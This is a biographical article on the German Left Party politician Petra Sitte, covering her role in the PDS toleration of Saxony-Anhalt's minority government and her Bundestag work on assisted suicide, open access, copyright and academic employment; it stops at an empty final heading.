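# Petra Sitte: economist, state politician and Left Party spokesperson on research, technology and digital policy

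## Economics in Halle and leadership of the PDS in Saxony-Anhalt, 1979 to 2005

Petra Sitte, born in Dresden in 1960, is a German economist and politician of Die Linke (the Left Party). She led her party's members in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt from 1990 to 2004 and sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2005 to 2025, working on research, technology and digital policy. Her career included the first arrangement in which the successors to East Germany's ruling party kept a state government in office, and the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020.

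East Germany's ruling party was the Socialist Unity Party (SED). After the upheaval of 1989, its successor took the name Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), which merged into Die Linke in 2007. Saxony-Anhalt is one of the eastern states re-established in 1990. Like every German state, it has its own parliament, the Landtag, which meets in Magdeburg, passes state laws and the state budget, and elects the premier. A party's members in a Landtag form a parliamentary group (Fraktion) with its own leadership, staff and procedural rights. When a party has no ministers, the group's chair is usually its most prominent post.

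### Halle, 1979 to 1990

Sitte finished school in 1979 and studied economics at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg. She received her diploma, the standard first degree, in 1983 and her doctorate in 1987, after a research studentship and a fixed-term post as an assistant. The members' handbooks of the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt list the doctorate as Dr. oec., a doctorate in economics, but do not give the subject of her thesis. The 1995 edition also lists a "B-Aspirantur", a place for candidates working towards the second, higher doctorate of the East German system, but her later entries do not list that degree.

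The economics taught at East German universities differed from that taught in the West. Its theory was Marxist political economy, and its practical side was planning, which meant setting output targets, allocating materials and labour, and fixing prices. Müller (1993), a study written after the planned economy had ended, identifies the model's basic assumption as the belief that one centre can steer the development of a whole economy. Official doctrine went further and held that socialism obeyed a law of planned, proportional development. It therefore treated booms and slumps as features of capitalism, and economists in the planned economies did little research on cycles at home.

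In 1988 and 1989 Sitte was second secretary of the university's district leadership of the Free German Youth (FDJ), the state youth organisation. Her entry in the March 2001 handbook of the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt includes this post and her seat on the federal executive of the PDS, which she held from 1997 to 2002. It lists neither SED membership nor a date for her joining the PDS. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because entries varied between editions. The 2001 entry for her colleague Gudrun Tiedge lists no SED membership, but the edition published after June 2004 lists her as a member from 1978.

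Sitte first held elected office on Halle's city council, where she served from May to December 1990 and chaired her party's group. That year she also joined the Bund Demokratischer WissenschaftlerInnen, an association of left-leaning academics. In October she entered the first Landtag and became chair of its PDS group at the age of 29.

### How the Magdeburg model worked

For four years the group sat in opposition to a coalition of the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP, which went through three premiers. The election of 26 June 1994 ended the coalition but left no obvious replacement. According to *Sehnsucht nach Freiheit* (2024), an issue of the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's magazine, the CDU won 34.4 percent of the vote and the Social Democrats (SPD) 34.0. The PDS rose to 19.9 percent, the Greens narrowly won seats with 5.1, and the FDP lost all of its seats. The CDU now had 37 seats,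 the SPD 36, the PDS 21 and the Greens 5. The SPD and the Greens wanted to govern together, but they had only 41 of the 99 seats.

A coalition with the PDS would have had 62 seats. But so soon after the end of the dictatorship, governing with the SED's successor was taboo for the CDU and much of the SPD. In *Zur Akzeptanz der PDS in der politischen Konkurrenz*, Neugebauer counts this among the differences between the eastern and western party systems, since not all parties in the East regarded one another as possible partners in government.

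The solution was toleration, under which a party outside the government lets a minority government take office and pass laws. Roland Claus, the PDS's state chairman, had suggested this during the campaign. Reinhard Höppner, the SPD's candidate for premier, had ruled it out before the election but adopted the idea the day after.

The PDS could let the government win an ordinary vote by abstaining, since the SPD and the Greens outnumbered the CDU by 41 to 37. If it voted with the CDU, the government lost by 58 to 41. The balance was similar in the specialist committees, which had 13 members each. According to the 1995 list of the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt, the CDU had five members, the SPD four, the Greens one and the PDS three. The government parties and the CDU were therefore tied at five votes each, and Sitte's party held the deciding votes.

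The Landtag met for eleven hours on 21 July 1994 to elect a premier. Höppner received 40 votes in the first ballot and 45 in the second, short of the 50 the constitution required. The CDU then sought to dissolve the new parliament, but 58 members voted against it. The third ballot required only a majority of the votes cast, and Höppner won by 48 to 37 with ten abstentions. Since the SPD and the Greens had only 41 members between them, at least seven of his votes came from elsewhere, almost certainly from the PDS.

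Sitte chaired the group that had to deliver those votes, but others handled the routine bargaining. Wulf Gallert, then the PDS group's parliamentary manager, met regularly with his SPD counterpart Jens Bullerjahn. In the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's magazine *Zwischenruf 02/2024* (2024), Gallert recalls the arrangement as a great risk to the PDS's credibility. He gives much of the credit to Hans-Jochen Tschiche, the respected civil rights campaigner who led the Greens in the Landtag and whose support, he says, made the step legitimate. He considers the lack of a coalition agreement a drawback, but says the PDS had stopped being an opposition party, helped to shape policy and got many of its demands through.

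*Keine Hürden für Herrn Höppner* (Vogel, 1998), written closer to the events, gives a shorter list of the PDS's achievements. Vogel reported that the party had used consultations before each budget to prevent about 400 million marks of planned cuts to municipal investment. It had also obtained a rescue fund for firms in trouble, a youth programme with some 300 jobs for social workers, and higher payments per place for day nurseries. He also counted a 1995 decision to cut staff at the state's domestic intelligence service, but judged that the party had achieved practically nothing in other areas.

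Vogel wrote for *Jungle World*, a left-wing weekly critical of compromise, while Gallert was defending his own work thirty years later. Their accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Most of the gains on Vogel's list cost money, and a minority government repeatedly needs other parties' support to pass its budget. The PDS could bargain over those budget votes, but it had much less leverage on questions where the SPD could turn to the CDU instead.

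Some in the PDS thought toleration too modest. Dambroth's *Der ‘PDS-Richtungsstreit’* quotes Helmut Holter, party chair in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, who mocked it at the party's congress in January 1997 as "political petting" with the SPD that comrades mistook for the height of satisfaction. Holter wanted the PDS to hold ministries, which it did from 1998 in a coalition with the SPD in Schwerin.

### Support without conditions, 1998

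In the next state election, in April 1998, the far-right German People's Union (DVU) unexpectedly won 12.9 percent. The Greens and the FDP missed the threshold for seats, and the SPD was the largest party but had neither a majority nor a partner. It opened talks with the CDU about a grand coalition, but the talks failed. The PDS made no demands during the talks or after they failed.

A PDS state conference in May recommended that the group promise to elect an SPD premier if a coalition with the CDU was out of the question. Sitte indicated that the only request from the party executive and the group was to talk with Höppner first. The PDS stopped insisting on a written toleration agreement and dropped its call to dismiss the economics minister, Klaus Schucht, a former manager of the Treuhand, the agency that had privatised East German industry.

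Sitte explained the choice in an interview with Vogel (1998), in *Pragmatisch gegen die DVU*. She said the PDS had wanted the SPD to know, throughout its negotiations with the CDU, that it had another option and only needed to take it. The PDS therefore had to avoid creating obstacles during that phase.

This sounded to Vogel like toleration at any price. He objected that the PDS was in a strong position, because the SPD's national manager, Franz Müntefering, had just conceded that other eastern states might copy the model. He asked whether it would not be wiser to push harder.

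Sitte did not claim that the PDS had said what it wanted in return. She replied that Höppner had known the party's main points for four years and treated them with a certain disregard. The SPD had refused outright both the written agreement and Schucht's dismissal, and she said the PDS had to accept this whether or not it annoyed her. She would keep trying as long as she saw a chance of achieving some of the party's aims without a written text, an approach she admitted was rather pragmatic.

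Her argument holds for the weeks of the coalition talks. An SPD-CDU coalition would not have needed the PDS, and a list of demands could have pushed the two parties into forming one. The argument is weaker for the period after the talks collapsed, when Höppner had no alternative to the PDS and might have accepted a condition. Sitte's answer for this second phase was that the SPD would not sign.

The federal election due that autumn helps explain the refusal. Gerhard Schröder was running for chancellor and keeping his distance from the PDS, while the CDU's general secretary, Peter Hintze, was indirectly comparing the party with the Nazis. A signed paper would have looked very much like a coalition. One of the PDS's members of the Landtag told Vogel that the party felt it had to shield Höppner from attacks by his own headquarters in Bonn. But Rosemarie Hein, by then the PDS's state chair, admitted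 that she had taken a good deal of abuse at campaign meetings for the compromises of the first four years, and the phrase "toleration at zero cost" was already in circulation.

The DVU's success also prompted a second, more contentious proposal. Sitte had written to the chair of the CDU, offering to discuss why he suddenly considered the PDS left-wing extremists and what joint action against the DVU might look like, again without anything in writing. She said the CDU had cared more about excluding the PDS than about confronting the far right. Vogel pointed out that the main motion at the PDS party conference accused the CDU of having promoted racism through its law-and-order politics, and asked how the PDS could fight the DVU alongside such a party. Sitte answered that the CDU was too important a force to leave out and had to be compelled to take part in the discussion.

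Sitte also criticised her own group. It had tabled many motions on right-wing extremism, but she now thought it had relied too much on parliamentary initiatives and left the work outside parliament to individual members. She did not attribute the vote to unemployment alone. People wrote to her that they had nothing against foreigners who behaved "decently", and she saw a racist assumption in that demand for conformity. She traced some of this attitude back to East Germany, which professed anti-racism. When she went out with foreign students there, restaurants had refused to serve her and staff or guests had insulted her.

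The CDU showed no interest in the offer, but the problem it addressed remained after the DVU was gone. In May 2026, with the far-right AfD polling as high as 42 percent in Saxony-Anhalt, Die Linke was arguing over whether to tolerate a CDU-led minority government. The party's youth organisation called the idea irresponsible in an interview with Grigutsch (2026), *Ist Schwerdtners Ansatz der richtige?*.

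### The police bill and the end of the model

From 1998 the SPD governed alone. In March 2001, a month after one member had left its group, it had 46 seats, the CDU 28 and the PDS 25. The SPD could pass a bill with the votes of either party, and its interior minister, Manfred Püchel, made use of this. He proposed a police law that allowed video surveillance of "dangerous places", preventive custody of up to fourteen days and checks on main roads without suspicion. The PDS state executive resolved in November 1999 not to accept a reduction of basic rights. Püchel announced that he would resign if the bill failed.

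Matthias Gärtner, one of Sitte's deputies, told Bickel in *»Es gibt keinen Kompromiss«* (2000) that he would not vote for the stricter police law in any form. He expected the SPD to pass it with the CDU and the DVU if necessary. He said toleration would continue, though under considerable strain, because a majority in the PDS wanted it to. The SPD and PDS were negotiating a work plan of more than 60 joint projects for the rest of the term, and Gärtner also wanted a firmer rule that neither party would vote against the other on important questions. Bickel observed in *Regieren geht über Tolerieren* (2000) that the PDS had little choice but to carry on, since it had no ministers to withdraw. Many PDS members also liked the law.

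The experience in Schwerin suggests that holding out for a written text in 1998 would not have helped Sitte in the police dispute. The PDS had a full coalition agreement in Schwerin, and the SPD broke it over a school reform. That breach was Gärtner's reason for not wanting a coalition in Magdeburg. In the police dispute, the PDS could not stop the SPD from finding votes elsewhere, and a written agreement would not have changed that.

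By the spring of 2002, eight years of toleration by the PDS had weakened Premier Höppner more than the PDS itself. Unemployment had been 19.2 percent the previous August, the highest of any German state, and the state's economy had shrunk in 2001. *Kein bisschen Toleranz mehr* (Beucker 2002) reports a survey of the popularity of state politicians in which Höppner came ninth, behind Sitte and his own interior minister. Polls put the PDS at 26 percent and the SPD at 24. The PDS began to talk of a coalition under its own premier, probably Roland Claus, by then chair of its group in the Bundestag. Sitte confirmed only that he was "one of several candidates". Höppner called such ideas fantasies and ruled out a PDS premier on principle.

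Polls before the election of 21 April 2002 had given the CDU and the FDP a combined 41 percent, too little to govern, but the two parties won a majority and took office in May. With no minority government left to tolerate, the PDS went back into opposition. The 2002 handbook of the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt still lists Sitte as chair of the PDS group.

Sitte stepped down as chair of the PDS parliamentary group in June 2004, after almost fourteen years, in a leadership change that also brought in a new parliamentary manager and deputy chair. Her formal duties in Magdeburg had hardly included research policy. In 1995 her only listed assignment besides the chair was the council of elders, which arranges the Landtag's business, and other members held the group's seats on the education and science committee. By 2001 she had also joined a state study commission on the future of Saxony-Anhalt.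 After stepping down as chair, she remained an ordinary member of the Landtag until 2005, when she moved to the Bundestag.

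## Offices and elections in the Bundestag, 2005 to 2025

Voters in a German federal election have two votes. The first is for a candidate in one of 299 constituencies, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The second is for a party's list of candidates in the voter's state and largely determines how many seats each party holds. A party that wins fewer constituencies than its share of seats fills the rest from its lists. To qualify for list seats, a party normally needs 5 percent of the second votes nationwide, but winning three constituencies is also enough. Members elected by either route have the same rights.

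### One constituency win in five elections

Sitte won a constituency once, in 2009, and entered from the Saxony-Anhalt list in the other four elections.

| Election | Die Linke nationally | Winner in Halle | Sitte's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8.7 percent | Christel Riemann-Hanewinckel (SPD) | state list |
| 2009 | 11.9 percent | Petra Sitte | constituency |
| 2013 | 8.6 percent | Christoph Bergner (CDU) | state list |
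| 2017 | 9.2 percent | Christoph Bernstiel (CDU) | state list |
| 2021 | 4.9 percent | Karamba Diaby (SPD) | state list |

In 2005 the PDS ran as Linkspartei.PDS and opened its lists to the WASG, a new party of trade unionists and disappointed Social Democrats, mostly from the West. According to a brochure from Die Linke im Bundestag, the resulting parliamentary group had 54 members, 26 women and 28 men, some of whom belonged to neither party.

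The SPD had held Halle since 1994. With the CDU and the SPD also competing for the seat in 2009, 33.7 percent of the first votes was enough for Sitte to win it. According to Wikipedia's *Halle (electoral district)*, the constituency by then also included some surrounding municipalities. Her party won 16 constituencies that year, five of them in Saxony-Anhalt. In 2013 it kept only four, all in Berlin, and Halle went to the CDU.

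Sitte kept her seat in the Bundestag despite the defeat because she was also on the list. In July 2015 the local news site Hallespektrum (2015) reported how Halle's three Bundestag members had handled citizens' questions on the platform abgeordnetenwatch. Sitte had answered all eleven of hers and Bergner nine of eleven. Sitte's party colleague Roland Claus, who also represented Saxony-Anhalt, had answered none. The site added that such counts do not measure the quality of the answers.

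Sitte's last term began in 2021, when Die Linke fell just short of 5 percent of the vote. The party received list seats, including hers, only because Gregor Gysi and Gesine Lötzsch won constituencies in Berlin and Sören Pellmann won one in Leipzig. If any of the three had lost, Sitte would have left the Bundestag that autumn.

### Her offices in the parliamentary group

As a spokesperson in the Bundestag, Sitte presented her parliamentary group's line on research and technology, and later on digital policy. This party role carried no powers of its own. She also sat on the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment and, between 2017 and 2021, on the Digital Agenda Committee. As a committee member, she could question officials and vote on amendments before a bill returned to the full house.

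The posts in the group's leadership are easier to date because *Vorstände der Fraktionen und Gruppen* (2026), a chapter of the Bundestag's statistical handbook, lists them term by term. It does not cover spokespeople, so it gives no exact dates for that role.

From 2005 to 2009 Sitte headed one of her parliamentary group's working groups, which gave her the rank of deputy leader. According to the Bundestag's *Arbeitskreise und Arbeitsgruppen* (2010), these working groups prepare business for the parliamentary group's full meeting. In smaller parties, each covers the fields of several Bundestag committees, so its head coordinates multiple spokespeople.

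After the 2009 election, the handbook lists Sitte as a deputy leader until 16 May 2010 and as head of a working group until November 2011. Lötzsch and Klaus Ernst gave up their deputy posts the same day in May, having just become the party's chairs. The handbook gives no reason for Sitte's departure as deputy leader, and it lists no leadership post for her in the last two years of that term.

She returned in October 2013 as First Parliamentary Manager. She negotiated the agenda and speaking times with the other groups and made sure that members turned up to vote. Wulf Gallert had held the equivalent post in her own group in Magdeburg. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, reported her appointment as part of a contested leadership settlement. Sahra Wagenknecht and the party's left wing wanted Wagenknecht to lead the group jointly with Gysi. Gysi prevented this, as he had in 2011,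 and Wagenknecht became first deputy. Eight other deputy posts gave the party's other currents a share in the leadership.

The job was unusually important in that term because the CDU/CSU and the SPD were about to govern together with some 80 percent of the seats, leaving Die Linke and the Greens with 127 of 631. The constitution requires a quarter of the members to force a committee of inquiry, so the two opposition parties together had too few seats to do so. The Bundestag's president, Norbert Lammert, said that all groups were willing to adjust the rules in the minority's favour, but also that a clear election result was not in itself unconstitutional.

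The first dispute was over the presidium, the president and vice-presidents who chair the sittings. The large parties wanted the SPD to have two vice-presidents, up from one in the previous term. Sitte told Das Parlament that this had a "Geschmäckle", a whiff of impropriety, but the SPD got its second post. In April 2014 the Bundestag changed its rules for that term so that 120 members could demand a committee of inquiry, a number the opposition could reach. Die Linke wanted such rights guaranteed in the constitution and went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected its application in 2016.

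Jan Korte succeeded her as First Parliamentary Manager after the 2017 election, and Sitte again became head of a working group, with deputy rank in the parliamentary group. She held that post until 2021, which is why she has been described as the parliamentary group's deputy leader in those years.

Sitte kept her seat in the 2021 election, but the Bundestag handbook no longer lists her in the group's leadership after that date. The group had shrunk from 69 members to 39, and the number of working groups fell from six to four. Nicole Gohlke, a Munich member and the group's longtime spokesperson on education and science, took over one of the four and was a deputy leader from 2021 to 2024, according to her Bundestag biography.

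### The assisted-suicide bill

Sitte's most visible legislative work with other parties was on assisted suicide, which lay outside her usual fields. In November 2015 the Bundestag made it a crime to assist suicide "geschäftsmäßig", meaning repeatedly, whether or not for profit. The law was aimed mainly at right-to-die associations, but doctors who helped more than one patient also had reason to fear prosecution. Sitte had sponsored a rival bill with the Green politicians Renate Künast and Kai Gehring that would have allowed associations to help and banned only assistance for profit. It received 52 of 599 votes.

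On 26 February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban. It held that the right to personal self-determination includes the freedom to end one's own life and to accept help that others offer, whether or not one is terminally ill. The ban had left people with almost no practical way to use this freedom. The court allowed parliament to regulate assistance, for example through counselling and waiting periods, as long as people still had real access to it. It also held that nobody can be obliged to help.

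Sitte presented a bill based on this ruling in January 2021, together with Katrin Helling-Plahr and Otto Fricke of the FDP and Karl Lauterbach and Swen Schulz of the SPD. It stated a right to seek help and required the states to provide a network of counselling centres. It would have allowed doctors to prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who had reached the decision freely, normally at least ten days after counselling. It would also have amended the narcotics law, which prevented such prescriptions.

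Opponents feared that assisted suicide would become an ordinary service and that old, ill or lonely people would feel pressure to use it so as not to be a burden. They also doubted that counsellors could distinguish a settled decision from a treatable depression in a counselling session. This second objection was the stronger one, since the court had made free will the condition of the right and the proposed counsellors did not have to be psychiatrists. But supporters could also cite the ruling, because a law that requires more examinations comes closer to the practical barrier the court had just removed.

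The Bundestag held a general debate in April 2021 but did not vote before the election, so the bill lapsed at the end of the term. Sitte and Helling-Plahr introduced a revised version in 2022 and later merged it with a bill led by Künast, who had worked with Sitte in 2015. The joint text lengthened the minimum interval between counselling and prescription to three weeks and allowed exceptions for people in extreme suffering.

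A competing bill, led by Lars Castellucci of the SPD, would have restored the criminal ban with exceptions. Anyone seeking help would normally have needed counselling and two psychiatric examinations at least three months apart. Kathrin Vogler, also of Die Linke, was among the bill's sponsors. The parties had left the question to each member's conscience, so neither woman was going against a group position.

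Both bills on assisted suicide failed on 6 July 2023. Castellucci's received 304 votes in favour and 363 against, with 23 abstentions. The bill Sitte supported received 287 in favour and 375 against, with 20 abstentions. Members then voted 688 to one for a motion to strengthen suicide prevention. Assisted suicide remained legal, as it had been since the court's ruling, but without the counselling system or prescription rules that Sitte's side had wanted.

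### The loss of group status

A parliamentary group in the Bundestag must contain at least 5 percent of the members, which meant 37 of the 736 at the time. Die Linke had started the term with 39 and lost one in October 2023, when Thomas Lutze joined the SPD, so it could lose only one more and still remain a group.

That same month Wagenknecht and nine allies left the party to prepare one of their own, after years of conflict over migration, Russia and the party's direction. One of the nine was Amira Mohamed Ali, until then co-chair of the parliamentary group. According to the handbook, the ten left the group on 14 November. The remaining 28 members were nine short of the minimum for a parliamentary group, and the group dissolved on 6 December. A week earlier, Sitte had used the group's place in question time to ask the government what had become of its promised network of clinics for Long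 Covid and ME/CFS, the chronic fatigue syndrome (Sitte, 2023, *Rede in der 140. Sitzung*, plenary record).

Members without a group keep their seats and can still vote in the full house. They can sit on a committee and speak there but cannot vote, and they have little speaking time. They also lose the group's public funding and shared staff. In this case, 108 employees faced losing their jobs.

The party had been in a similar position from 2002 to 2005, when Petra Pau and Lötzsch were its only members in the Bundestag. Both had won their constituencies, but the PDS had missed the 5 percent threshold. In a portrait in Das Parlament (2025), Pau recalls that she and Lötzsch could speak for three minutes at most. They sat on office chairs behind the SPD, with no desk or telephone.

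The 28 were better off because there were enough of them for the Bundestag to recognise them in February 2024 as a "Gruppe", a smaller association with some of a full group's rights. They regained votes in committee and could again table motions and put written questions to the government as a body, but they still lacked a full group's right to demand a roll-call vote. Pau said they had wanted to test in court how far a majority's customs can bind a smaller party, but the early election intervened. Sitte held none of the leadership posts in the new association, which was so short of people that one of its four working groups had no named head.

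### Leaving the Bundestag

The governing coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP collapsed in November 2024, and the election was brought forward to 23 February 2025. Sitte, who was 64 and had sat in a state or federal parliament since October 1990, did not stand. The farewell pages of Das Parlament list her among 147 departing members but do not give her reasons. Fourteen of the 147, including Pau, Lötzsch and Korte, belonged to Die Linke, half of its remaining members in the Bundestag. With the party's survival in doubt, their departure seemed an exodus, but Die Linke recovered to 8.8 percent of the vote and could form a full parliamentary group again. Sitte's mandate ended when the new Bundestag met on 25 March.

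Janina Böttger stood for Die Linke in Halle. In the official count by Stadt Halle (Saale) (2025), which covers the city but not the rest of the constituency, Alexander Raue of the AfD came first with 27.3 percent of the first votes, ahead of the CDU with 21.3 and the SPD with 19.8. Böttger entered the Bundestag through the state list, and Die Linke im Bundestag's *Ausschussbesetzung 21. WP* (2025) lists her in the new group's committee assignments that May. No new public office or party post is documented for Sitte since she left the Bundestag.

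## Positions on research, technology and digital policy

Die Linke never joined a federal government, so Sitte spent her twenty years in the Bundestag in opposition. Her group in the state parliament in Magdeburg had held the deciding votes under a minority government. Federal governments, however, had their own majorities until the last months of her final term, and coalition agreements regularly commit the partners to vote together.

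A spokesperson still has several ways to act. A parliamentary group can use a motion to ask the Bundestag to take a position or call on the government to act, though a motion has no legal force even if it passes. The group can also introduce its own bill, propose amendments to the government's bills, or put forward a resolution to accompany the final vote. Written questions oblige the government to answer in public, normally within two weeks. Gohlke, Sitte and colleagues used them in *Prekäre Arbeitsverhältnisse in der Wissenschaft* to press the coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP on its 2021 promise to reform academic contracts. When a bill or motion goes to committee, each group names a rapporteur to follow it.

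An opposition group loses nearly every vote on its own proposals. It can still make the government give reasons, bring its proposals before experts and leave a detailed draft that a later majority may use. It is hard to establish whether the group caused a later change, because scientific organisations, other parties or the European Union had often asked for the same thing.

### The right to republish research

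Sitte's fullest record is on open access, the principle that anyone should be able to read research online free of charge. In the April motion *Wissenschaftliche Urheberinnen und Urheber stärken*, Sitte, Alpers and colleagues (2011) wrote that the public pays for journals at almost every stage: it employs most of the researchers who write the articles and those who review them unpaid, often subsidises the printing, and then buys the journals back through university libraries. They put the subsidies at up to 80 percent of publishers' costs and the returns of large publishers at up to 70 percent. They gave no source for either figure, and the second looks high, since Elsevier, the largest of these publishers, was reporting operating margins of about 36 percent.

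Authors had been able to recall their rights once a printed issue was out of print, but the move to online journals had also ended this option, because an online journal never goes out of print. Some publishers let authors republish, and about 20 percent of journal articles were free to read elsewhere. But this permission depended on each contract, and the publisher could revoke it.

Sitte and her co-signatories therefore wanted a right of republication that no contract could remove. An SPD bill already proposed one for articles in periodicals and edited volumes, but only for non-commercial use and after a wait of six or twelve months. Sitte's broader version also covered dissertations, because doctoral candidates have little bargaining power with publishers. It let authors keep the publisher's page layout so that readers could cite either copy in the same way.

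In April the signatories had argued that their proposal left academic freedom untouched because it was a right and not a duty. Seven months later, in *Die Ergebnisse öffentlicher Forschung für alle zugänglich machen*, Sitte, Behrens and colleagues (2011) called for a duty as well. Researchers funded mainly by the federal government would normally have to publish open access from the start, and otherwise deposit their work in a free archive within six months. The signatories also wanted the federal government to seek the same rule for all public universities. They argued that researchers would remain free not to publish at all. This defence is weaker than the one in April because academic freedom is usually taken to include the choice of where to publish, which a rule about first publication restricts.

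By 2013 no group on the research committee opposed open access in principle. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2013) records how the committee dealt with an SPD motion on the subject that April. The CDU/CSU saw no need for further steps, the FDP thought the government's own plans had made the motion redundant, and both voted against it. The SPD and the Greens voted in favour. Die Linke abstained, although it had called for a duty to publish openly since 2011. It objected to the twelve-month wait, which the government defended as protection for publishers, and to the lack of a plan for the necessary computer systems, for which it wanted a federal programme. Nicole Gohlke was the rapporteur, so this was the group's position, not a statement by Sitte.

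The professors' objection was more awkward, because they were the authors whom the right was supposed to strengthen. The Deutscher Hochschulverband's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Hochschulverbandes* rejected the republication right outright, on behalf of 28,000 academics and, by the association's own count, more than 60 percent of appointed university professors. A right that authors may leave unused places little burden on an unwilling professor, but it could become the first step towards an obligation, which Sitte's November motion had proposed.

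The legal affairs committee considered her April motion at a public hearing on 10 June 2013. According to the Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2013), the hearing also covered the government's copyright bill, a rival SPD bill, two Green motions and a bill by Sitte. The invited experts included a publisher, the booksellers' association's chief lawyer and the secretary general of the Max Planck Society. The Bundestag's *2. Änderungs-/Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2013) shows that Sitte was Die Linke's rapporteur on the government bill in the research committee, and she had the same role in the culture committee. Both committees were only advisory, and Halina Wawzyniak spoke for the group in the legal affairs committee, which had the lead.

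On 27 June 2013 the Bundestag passed the government's bill. Authors received a republication right on narrower terms than Sitte had proposed.

| | Sitte's motion of April 2011 | Act of June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Works | all mainly publicly funded publications, including books | articles in periodicals, from research at least half publicly funded |
| Waiting period | six months at most | twelve months |
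| Commercial republication | allowed | excluded |
| Form | publisher's layout allowed | author's accepted manuscript |
| Contracts excluding the right | void | void |

The Greens had also asked why academics at universities should benefit only if a public grant paid for their project. Sitte's wording would have covered research funded from a university's ordinary budget as well.

With the act, the majority passed a resolution, reprinted in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Nutzung verwaister und vergriffener Werke* (2013), that overlapped a good deal with her November motion. Both called for open licences, lasting archives for research data, connected repositories and recognition for open publications in academic assessment. Sitte wanted to oblige authors, while the coalition wanted to encourage them and proposed a fund for publication fees. A Bundestag study commission had by then also recommended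 a binding right of this kind, according to open-access.network's *German Bundestag Resoundingly Supports Open Access to Scientific Research*. The overlap is therefore not evidence that anyone copied from her.

### Copyright for teaching, research and libraries

Sitte's bill at the 2013 hearing concerned orphan works, whose rights holders cannot be found. The bill (Bundestag, 2011) would have let digital copies stay online even if the rights holder later came forward. The 2013 act instead followed an EU directive and lets such a rights holder end the use.

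In July 2015, Hupach, Sitte and colleagues (2015), in *Verleihbarkeit digitaler Medien entsprechend analoger Werke in Öffentlichen Bibliotheken sicherstellen*, called for public libraries to be able to lend digital media on the same terms as printed works. A library may lend any printed book it has bought, but it needs a licence to lend an e-book, which the publisher can refuse. Publishers feared losing sales because digital copies do not wear out and can be borrowed from home.

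Almost two years passed before the legal committee dealt with the motion, alongside a government bill on copyright for education and research. According to the committee's recommendation of June 2017, the CDU/CSU and the SPD rejected the motion, Die Linke supported it and the Greens abstained. The CDU/CSU and SPD coalition also had a majority in the full Bundestag, where it passed the government bill at the end of that month.

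That act replaced scattered permissions with a more orderly set. For example, teachers could now use up to 15 percent of a published work in class without asking the publisher. Die Linke voted against the bill in committee. In November 2011, Sitte had called for one general exception for science, but the act listed separate exceptions, each with its own limits. Sitte, Hupach and colleagues (2017) proposed a resolution for the final debate, *Entschließungsantrag*, which started from the premise that education and science need intensive use of protected works.

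The new permissions were also due to expire after five years, a concession to publishers worried about the textbook market. In October 2019, Sitte, Achelwilm and colleagues (2019) demanded in *Rechtssicherheit für Forschung und Lehre* that the Bundestag lift the time limit. Their reason, as the title indicates, was legal certainty, since a university could hardly build its digital teaching on rules that might lapse in 2023.

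The copyright reform of May 2021 made this demand law by removing the time limit, and a government evaluation a year later judged the rules broadly successful. Sitte's motion was probably not the decisive cause, since a 2019 EU directive had meanwhile required member states to have permanent exceptions for digital teaching and for the automated analysis of texts and data. She was not satisfied with the reform as a whole, and Sitte, Barrientos and colleagues (2021) again proposed their own resolution in *Entschließungsantrag*.

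### Fixed-term contracts and university budgets

German employment law normally requires an employer to justify repeated fixed-term contracts. A statute, the Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz, exempts universities and research institutes for up to six years before a doctorate and another six after it, with a longer second period in medicine. Many academics therefore work under a series of short contracts into their forties, and must leave if they don't find a permanent post.

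The grand coalition's December 2015 amendment to the statute required contract lengths to be "appropriate" to the qualification sought. *Änderungsantrag* (Gohlke, Hupach and colleagues, 2015), which Sitte also signed, called for a stricter standard tied to the subject concerned. Sitte was first signatory of *Prekäre Arbeitsbedingungen in der Wissenschaft wirksam bekämpfen* (Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues, 2018), which cited the February 2017 federal report on young researchers as new evidence of how insecure these jobs were.

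The research ministry's main argument for the exemption was that fixed terms ensured turnover. It said in an explanatory video that they kept one generation from blocking all the posts. The video became notorious in 2021, when researchers responded with accounts of their own careers. The argument is a serious one for training positions, because a university that made every doctoral candidate permanent would soon have no room for new ones. It is much less convincing for people who have spent ten years on fixed-term contracts teaching the same courses or running the same laboratory, because that work is permanent.

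Sitte made her last attempts to improve researchers' working conditions as her parliamentary group declined. She was the second signatory, after Gohlke, of a motion against chains of fixed-term contracts. The committee's report on the motion, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Bundestag, 2023), is dated 29 November 2023, a week before the group dissolved. In March 2024, Gohlke, Sitte and colleagues (2024) described researchers on half and quarter posts that barely covered the rent in *Gute Wissenschaft braucht gute Arbeitsbedingungen*, and called for an immediate change of course.

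The government's own reform bill proposed minimum terms for first contracts and a shorter limit after the doctorate. *Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz nach dem Ampel-Aus* dates the bill to 29 May 2024 and its first reading to 16 October. The Bundestag (2024) held a joint expert hearing on the bill and Die Linke's motion on 13 November, a week after the coalition collapsed. The committee took up the motion again on 4 December, but no reform passed before the election. In May 2026, after Sitte's departure, Gohlke, Arndt and colleagues (2026) were still calling for reform in *Echte Perspektiven statt Kettenbefristungen*.

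Universities need steady income before they can offer permanent jobs, so contract law is only part of the problem. The states finance most of the universities' basic budgets, while the federal government long contributed through temporary programmes such as the Higher Education Pact, which paid for additional student places. In answers to an election questionnaire from DINI, a network of university libraries and computing centres, Die Linke proposed raising basic funding by more than five billion euros. The party also supported a motion in June 2017 to enlarge the pact and make it permanent. According to the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and the SPD voted the motion down in committee, and the Greens abstained. Two years later the same two governing parties agreed with the states on a permanent successor to the pact, but it provided far less than five billion euros of new federal money a year.

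### Ownership and access on the internet

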